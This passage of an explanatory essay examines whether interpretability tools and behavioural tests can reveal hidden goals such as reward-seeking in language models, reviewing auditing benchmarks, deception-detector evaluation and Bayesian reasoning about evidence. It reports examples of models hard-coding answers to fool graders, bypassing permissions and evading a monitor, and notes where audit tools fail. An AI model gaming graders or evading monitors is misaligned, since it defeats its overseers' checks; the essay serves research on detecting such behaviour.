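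Those internal tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training. They made almost no difference on the models that had learned from conversations, and on models with the tougher training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. One steering method, meant to make models more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

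Some individual results were much better. One model argues against laws that regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with an SAE, and 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 runs with text completion or prefilling, so even here it didn't need to look inside the model.

AuditBench tests whether an investigator can identify a behaviour, which is often easier than identifying the goal behind it. If the invoice assistant were one of the 56 models, an agent would succeed by reporting that it hard-codes answers, without having to determine whether it does so to please a grader or from habit.

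### From a clue to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the information needed to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't help the agent succeed, which the researchers call a tool-to-agent gap.

This was partly because the agent used the tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have said anyway. The researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

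Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For the model that hard-codes answers, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. In another case, it read summaries of conversations in which a model became increasingly enthusiastic, and decided that the model was a flatterer. The model's hidden behaviour was to become peppier as a conversation went on. A few cheerful replies fit both behaviours, so the agent needed to compare early replies with late ones.

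### Can the tools predict what a model would have done?

Planted behaviours give researchers a known answer to check explanations against, but they may be unlike the behaviours that ordinary training produces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to check explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to prompts, most of them taken from real conversations. An AI agent then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

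In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE. A second agent, the predictor, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. They left out cases in between. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could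 also use one of the tools up to five times.

The table gives the results for 1,294 edits. The score is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen edit that mattered above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
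| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers got the same result when they studied a different model, allowed more use of the tools, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions.

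The predictors paid attention to the tools, and doing so sometimes helped. In one case, a user asked Gemma to recommend a small model for a chatbot, and it suggested MiniLM, which can't write text. The predictor had to judge whether it would help to add that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can write and models that can't, and from this the predictor correctly inferred that the reminder would have no effect.

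In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor that used them predicted that Gemma had simply chosen one and that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it stopped Gemma from looking up the channel at all. The predictor without the NLA got this right.

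The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but both were already in the transcript given to the predictor. The predictor needed evidence of whether one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues checked the NLA's output for 479 edits that had changed the behaviour and found the causal connection stated for only 3 of them. The predictor also predicted "no effect" more often with the NLA. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

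The predictors could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study is therefore not evidence against steering or activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues also leave open whether the activations lack the causal information or the tools fail to find it.

### What a system card can say a model believed

In its system cards, which report how it tested new models, Anthropic uses tools like these to describe what a model was thinking. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, discuss how far readers should trust such descriptions. One example is that a model that got around a restriction "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy".

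This claim about a belief is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought the bypass illegitimate. That is a prediction about what the model would do in different circumstances, and the tools did not help with such predictions in the CHIVE study. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them, for example by changing the prompt or the activations.

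Karvonen and colleagues say their study is an imperfect guide to the interpretability results in system cards. Most of the behaviours they found were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas a model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations for the tools to find. System cards also tend to report cases where a tool's output was unusually specific, and such output may be more reliable than average. But anyone with access to the model could have answered CHIVE's questions by running the edits, and they think failure on cases this easy to check is a discouraging sign for cases that nobody can check.

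Most system-card examples also don't show what a careful reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four published cases in which an NLA had helped to explain a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, trained before the cases became public, and asked for five possible causes, repeating this ten times for each model and case. The published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and it was always the first guess for the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's wrong answer. The NLA may still have helped researchers choose between possible causes, but they probably didn't need it to think of the right one.

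### Why planted goals may be easier to find

All three tools in the CHIVE study had helped investigators find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting leaves an obvious trace, because the planted idea is active even where it is unrelated to the conversation. For example, when a model has been trained to keep a word secret, researchers can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active at the start of the model's reply but appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so its presence in the activations does not stand out.

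A grader-pleasing goal that arose in ordinary training might be just as hard to notice. Programming tasks often come with tests, so a representation of tests in the invoice assistant would not stand out. But most of CHIVE's behaviours were responses to particular prompts, whereas a lasting goal might also be represented in unrelated conversations. If the assistant still represented its grader while chatting about the weather, that would be nearly as easy to notice as chocolate in an omelette.

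How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well the tools worked varied widely between versions, and a training method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard to find.

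The researchers then trained 96 more models on answers written by models that already had a quirk. These students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles were much worse at finding it. The oracles' average accuracy was 16.3% for students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. One possible reason is that the documents and conversations researchers write to plant a quirk have an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in the model, whereas students are trained only on ordinary answers that contain the quirk.

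Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers worked them into one of a model's original training stages instead of adding them afterwards. This is closer to how an unwanted goal would arise, so the result suggests most auditing games are too easy. The tools did best when they could compare a model with an earlier copy that lacked the quirk, which the developers of a real model may not have. Szablewski and colleagues caution that their models had only about a billion weights and that a quirk such as liking Italian food is a poor substitute for deception.

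### Who marks the marking scheme?

To test their tools on real deception instead of planted quirks, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has such examples. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. Labeling an example as strategic deception means making a claim about what the system believes and wants, which is what the detector is meant to reveal.

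A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test whether the dog tries something else when its owner is obviously sceptical. The same question arises with language models. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of criticising some nationalities.

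Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one test, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents and is told about an incident that nobody else knows of. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, while describing its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. The test counts this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise, and a model that really believes it is Qwen isn't lying when it says so.

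Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by planting beliefs through training, so that they would know what a model believed. They now think this mostly shifts the difficulty to checking whether the training worked. Training a model to say false things changes its behavior but may not change its beliefs. Training it on documents about a false fact only sometimes makes it believe the fact, and researchers have to check using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model.

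The same doubt applies to the answers in the 2025 auditing game. Anthropic's researchers knew what they had trained the model on, but they inferred its goal from its behaviour, mainly from the way it exploited five reward-model errors they had held back. That is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned 47 separate habits. It is weaker evidence that the model wanted a high score for itself, rather than playing the part of an AI that reward models had corrupted. An investigator who traced the behaviour to reward-model errors would get the same credit in either case. The game measures how often investigators can recover the trainers' own description of the model. That is useful because a tool that can't do this is unlikely to find goals that nobody has described.

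Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually take an animal's goals for granted. A dog that runs to its bowl probably wants food, so we can infer that it believes there is food in the bowl. With a language model, we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does, and that developers would need such evidence before pausing a product because of a detector's alarm. They see some promise in studying models that act as well as talk, because a model's actions can contradict what it says. For example, an assistant might submit a hard-coded answer and then tell the user it has written a general sorting program. They caution, though, that behaviour outside the laboratory usually has more possible explanations, and that today's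 models may not deceive strategically there at all.

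## Does doubt about the interpretation cancel the internal evidence or only weaken it?

The developers of the invoice assistant can measure its activations exactly, but a sceptic can dispute every label they give those activations. The same pattern may then have two readings, each favouring a different one of the developers' two original hypotheses about the assistant's goal. Sometimes this means they gained nothing by looking inside, and probability theory helps to show when.

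### The regress argument

The sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. An internal measurement favours H2 over H1 only given a bridge assumption, such as "this pattern encodes what the grader wants".
2. The evidence fits a rival assumption equally well, such as "this pattern encodes what the user needs", and on that assumption the same measurement favours H1.
3. Any further measurement that might decide between the two assumptions needs a bridge assumption of its own, which also has a rival.
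4. So internal evidence never favours either goal, and the developers know no more than they learned from behaviour.

This is a special case of an older argument. As the philosopher Magnus describes it, the familiar case for underdetermination starts from the observation that experiments often need auxiliary assumptions to count as evidence. These background claims connect a theory to what people can observe, and bridge assumptions are one kind. Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they took up brain imaging partly because rival accounts of the mind fitted the same behaviour. They then found that individual brain systems don't each have a single mental function, so activity in one doesn't reveal which function is at work.

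Magnus also holds that whether evidence underdetermines a choice between theories depends on the standard for choosing responsibly. If the standard is certainty, the sceptic wins easily. If the developers only want to know which hypothesis is more probable, an uncertain bridge assumption may still be useful. Larry Laudan made a similar complaint in 1990, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that defenders of underdetermination show only that people can keep a hypothesis whatever the evidence, but write as if keeping it were always reasonable. According to the encyclopedia, Quine would have rejected this reply because he thought our principles of good reasoning are also open to revision. But a sceptic who gives up ordinary probability theory to save a label is doubting much more than interpretability.

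### What a doubtful label costs

Suppose H1 and H2 each start with a probability of 0.5. The developers find a pattern labelled "grader" and get a positive reading, meaning that changing the pattern changes the code. If the label is right, suppose they had an 0.8 chance of this reading under H2 and an 0.1 chance under H1. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H2 | reading) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

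The table repeats the calculation with doubts about the label. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so it leaves them out.

| What the developers think of the "grader" label | Chance of the reading under H2 | Chance of the reading under H1 | Probability of H2 after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89 |
| It is right with probability 0.6; otherwise the reading is equally likely under both hypotheses | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.60 / 0.78 ≈ 0.77 |
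| It is exactly as credible as a rival label that reverses the 0.8 and the 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50 |
| A test has raised it to 0.9 and left the rival at 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 | 0.73 / 0.90 ≈ 0.81 |

In the second row, the developers think their label has a 40% chance of being wrong, perhaps because the pattern tracks something irrelevant like the length of the request. The reading still raises the probability of H2 from 0.5 to 0.77. In the third row, the rival label is "what the user needs". If that label is right, H1 predicts a positive reading. The two possibilities cancel exactly in this row, and it is the only one in which the sceptic's conclusion holds. Testing the label then restores most of the evidence.

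These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how often such labels are right. They also depend on the assumption that learning the assistant's goal would not by itself make either label more likely, which could be false. In the extreme case, the "grader" label is certainly right if H2 is true, and the rival is certainly right if H1 is true. The reading then has a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses, so it isn't evidence for either. A test that raised the probability of the "grader" label to 0.9 would also raise H2 to 0.9, even without the reading. Developers who trust the label only because they already believe H2 would likewise be counting their own opinion as evidence.

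### When the dispute really has just moved

With two opposed labels, let p be the probability that the first is right. The probability of H2 after the reading is

(0.1 + 0.7p) / 0.9.

This equals 0.5 only when p is 0.5. If p is 0.6, the probability of H2 rises to about 0.58, so a slight reason to prefer one label also slightly favors one goal. Relocation is therefore complete only when the rival readings are balanced and nobody can test them separately, since a test might upset the balance.

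Joshi and colleagues describe a case in which nobody can tell two concepts apart. Sparse shift autoencoders learn concepts from pairs of texts that differ in several ways, and under certain assumptions they provably recover the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them. The developers would have the same problem if what the user needs and what the grader requires always matched. They can usually avoid it by writing requests with sloppy tests, which can be passed without doing what the user needs.

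The sceptic's third step is still a worry, because a test of the label also rests on assumptions. Suppose the developers have seen the result and think there is a 0.7 chance that the test was sound. If it wasn't, the probability that the label is correct stays at 0.5. The overall probability that the label is correct is now 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and the probability of H2 falls from 0.81 to 0.72. If the test's soundness depends on another check that is equally doubtful, the probability of H2 falls to 0.65. After ten such layers it would be 0.51.

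So an endless chain of doubtful assumptions would cancel the evidence, but the chain is harmless if it soon reaches something that supporters of both hypotheses accept. The chain for the label "this code will pass the tests" soon reaches such a point because anyone can run the tests, but nobody has an equally simple check for the label "the assistant wants the code to pass".

### How new assumptions can break a tie

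In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that theories' dependence on auxiliary assumptions is a reason to doubt that two theories tied on the evidence will stay tied. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, a set of seminar slides (Singh, 2022), lays out their premises. One concerns the effect of new instruments. The others are that theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions and that scientists can discard these assumptions or add new ones. A tie may therefore break once someone adds a well-supported assumption.

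H1 and H2, for example, do not differ in what they predict about an activation direction that nobody has interpreted. Once researchers establish that the direction tracks whether code will pass its tests, they can run the intervention for which the two hypotheses predict different results. This interpretation is an added assumption that makes the experiment possible without changing either hypothesis.

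Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a theory even if the theory doesn't predict it. Their example is continental drift, which holds that every region of the earth once had a different latitude and longitude. It implies that climates have changed everywhere, and also that old iron-bearing rocks line up differently with the magnetic pole than they once did. Measurements of the rocks support the theory of drift, and through it the claim about climates, although that claim has no implications for magnetism. Similarly, evidence that reinforcement learning made another model seek reward can support H2 for the invoice assistant, although H2 isn't about other models. The developers may therefore have reasons to start with a probability other than 0.5.

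A correct prediction can also fail to support a theory, if we would expect the same result without the theory. For example, a theory might say that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. In a study, a thousand boys read scripture from the age of seven, and all of them reach puberty by sixteen. The theory predicted this result, but boys normally reach puberty by that age anyway. If the developers found only that the assistant represents its tests, they would have much the same kind of evidence for H2, because a helpful programmer also thinks about tests.

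One objection to Laudan and Leplin is that changing assumptions can also restore a tie. Tulodziecki gives the example of Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which the wave theory predicted and the particle theory didn't. Duhem thought physicists could have modified the particle theory to fit this result, but that doing so would have shown a lack of "good sense". Probability theory makes part of this idea more exact. Suppose a supporter of the "what the user needs" label explains away three failed predictions with three unrelated excuses, each with a 0.2 probability of being true. The probability that all three are true is 0.2³, or 0.008.

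Another objection is that scientists may be unable to confirm auxiliary assumptions separately from the theories they use them to test. Leplin relied on such separate confirmation in a 1997 book, and *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* criticises him for inconsistently admitting only assumptions that fit theories already confirmed. In interpretability, the worry is most serious when researchers confirm a label with a second tool that makes the same assumptions as the first. Laudan and Leplin's argument also shows only that some assumption may break a tie, and the developers still have to find it.

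The philosopher John Earman argued that even with Bayesian methods, like the calculation used here, underdetermination is more of a worry when we infer something unobservable than when we infer something observable that nobody has observed yet. The developers should therefore be more confident that the assistant will hard-code answers when tests are sloppy than that it values approval for its own sake.

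The calculation also leaves out hypotheses that nobody has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that such hypotheses often exist and later replace the accepted ones. Suppose H1 and H2 each have a prior probability of 0.4, and there is a 0.2 chance that the assistant has some unlisted goal under which the reading is as likely as it is under H2. If the label is certainly right, the reading still makes H2 eight times as probable as H1, but the probability of H2 is only 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.04 + 0.16) ≈ 0.62.

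### Does convincing evidence have to be behavioural?

Even good evidence may fail to persuade people. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argues that evidence of misalignment has to rest at least partly on behaviour to trigger a strong response, such as withdrawing an AI system from use. Greenblatt imagines a tool that reads an AI's internals and reports that an action will have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident. People can't see how the action would do harm, even after hearing an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that they would act on the report, even if theory and experiments supported the tool extremely well.

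This is a claim about what would persuade people, so it doesn't contradict the calculation. A developer could reasonably put H2 at 0.81 and still fail to convince a board of directors. One commenter on *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that evidence too obscure for most people is still useful to those who want correct beliefs. Greenblatt accepts that such evidence has uses. For example, staff who found it convincing could take more precautions with the system.

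Other commenters questioned the claim about persuasion. One wanted it tested against history, such as the campaigns to ban CFCs and regulate tobacco. Another pointed out that doctors sometimes intervene when a patient has no outward symptoms because of a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They trust the recording because similar patterns have predicted illness before, and people might come to trust a deception probe for the same reason. Greenblatt thought the probe would have to succeed many times on misalignment that arose in production models. That requirement seems fair, since a probe with that record would also give us much less reason to doubt its label.

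Greenblatt's main reply to the suggestion that internal methods are useless is that they can show researchers where to look. If a pattern associated with sloppy tests is unusually active on one kind of request, the developers can write more requests of that kind and see whether the assistant cheats. If it does, they would have an act that anyone can understand. Greenblatt warns them not to search too hard, because with enough pressure they might be able to make any model look misaligned.

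Internal evidence can also help to interpret an ambiguous act. Suppose the assistant hard-codes an answer, and the developers think this had a 0.6 chance of happening under H2 and a 0.3 chance under H1, because the assistant might have misread the request. The act alone raises H2 from 0.5 to 0.67. If they add the reading from the last row of the table, H2 reaches

(0.6 × 0.73) / (0.6 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.17) ≈ 0.90.

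This assumes the reading adds to what they learned from the act. Greenblatt expects internal evidence to play only a minor or moderate part in convincing others of such an interpretation.

Behavioural evidence is easier for most people to understand than internal evidence, but interpreting it also requires assumptions. Anthropic cautions that a striking transcript from an audit may be weak evidence of the risk in real use, because the situation might never arise outside the audit, or the model might have recognised the test and acted differently.

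### Separating H1 from H2 without reading activations

The contrastive training of Højmark and colleagues is a good comparison because it addresses the same question through behaviour alone. Their measure compares two copies of a model, one taught that the grader wants some feature of the output and the developer wants its opposite, and the other taught the reverse:

gap = (rate of the feature when only the grader wants it) − (rate of the feature when only the developer wants it).

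Højmark and colleagues compared four stages of o3's training on 14 sets of tasks, which included breaking a promise and trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For breaking a promise, the gap grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 late in training. The average gap grew when the grader was one of the two parties, but changed much less when the conflict was between, for example, users and a fictional EU law. This suggests that the model was becoming more responsive to graders in particular, and not just to anything it learned from documents.

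The method avoids labelling activations, but it still has bridge assumptions. The training has to change what the model believes about its grader without changing much else, and the model's concept of a grader has to match the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues took some care over this by using documents that describe what each party rewards but never show an AI acting on it, because a model could copy the behaviour in such examples.

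The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. An earlier version, which gave each model documents describing only one party's preference, failed because behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law. This showed that the earlier version relied on a false bridge assumption. The contrastive version doesn't need that assumption, and it identified the right party for all three models on short programming tasks.

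On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, not their method, which is the kind of adjustment Duhem had in mind. Their explanation has some independent support. Separate checks showed that this model had learned its role least well, and the original model had already leaned towards the grader. The explanation would be stronger if the researchers had predicted the exception before seeing it.

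Another check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that the first model had absorbed the training more strongly. Højmark and colleagues call this agreement mild evidence that the gap measures something real.

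The method is weaker at ruling out reward-seeking. The researchers had to revise their documents and training extensively before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean the documents failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might also notice the implanted beliefs and hide how they would act on them. And the method measures altered copies, so the developers have to assume the original would respond the same way.

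Internal evidence has different weaknesses. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention a monitor of activations that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. They point out that this doesn't directly measure reward-seeking. But the monitor reads the original model's activations during its ordinary training, which the contrastive method can't do.

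### Practices that reduce the doubt

Because the two methods can go wrong in different ways, using both is much better than using either twice. Suppose the developers take a second reading that relies on the same "grader" label, which they trust at 0.9, and it agrees with the first. The chance of both readings is 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.577 under H2 and 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.073 under H1, so H2 rises from 0.81 to 0.89. However many more readings they take with that label, H2 can never rise above 0.9, because the label might be wrong every time. If the second result instead comes from a method with an equally credible but separate bridge assumption, H2 reaches

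0.73² / (0.73² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.95.

A probe and contrastive training have nearly independent sources of error. Mislabelling the probe's direction doesn't affect the documents used in contrastive training, and any side effects of training on those documents can't affect a probe on the original model.

Researchers can also write down their predictions in advance. Suppose the developers examine five patterns that have nothing to do with the assistant's goal, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of giving a positive reading. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. If they report only that pattern and name it "grader", their evidence for H2 is worthless, but readers could not tell. Psychologists responded to similar problems with pre-registration, recording their hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. The developers could record the pattern, its label, the intervention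 and the result that each hypothesis predicts. They should also record which result would make them give up the label, which makes it harder to explain that result away later.

Behavioural studies also need to avoid circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measures how 12 features of a model's environment affect its unsanctioned behaviour, and takes explicit steps to avoid this circularity.

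A transcript-only baseline shows whether internal evidence adds anything to what a careful reader could conclude from the transcript. Suppose the assistant's transcript raises the probability of H2 to 0.8, and an NLA then describes the assistant as trying to satisfy its grader. If that description is only an inference from the same text, the probability should stay at 0.8. If developers instead treated the description as new evidence that is eight times as likely under H2 as under H1, they would raise the probability to 0.97.

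The developers can find out which case they are in by running the same kind of comparison as the CHIVE study, in which the tools gave no advantage over the transcript alone. If the tools gave no advantage with the invoice assistant either, the developers would have no reason to let the NLA's descriptions change their estimate of H2, however plausible they sounded.
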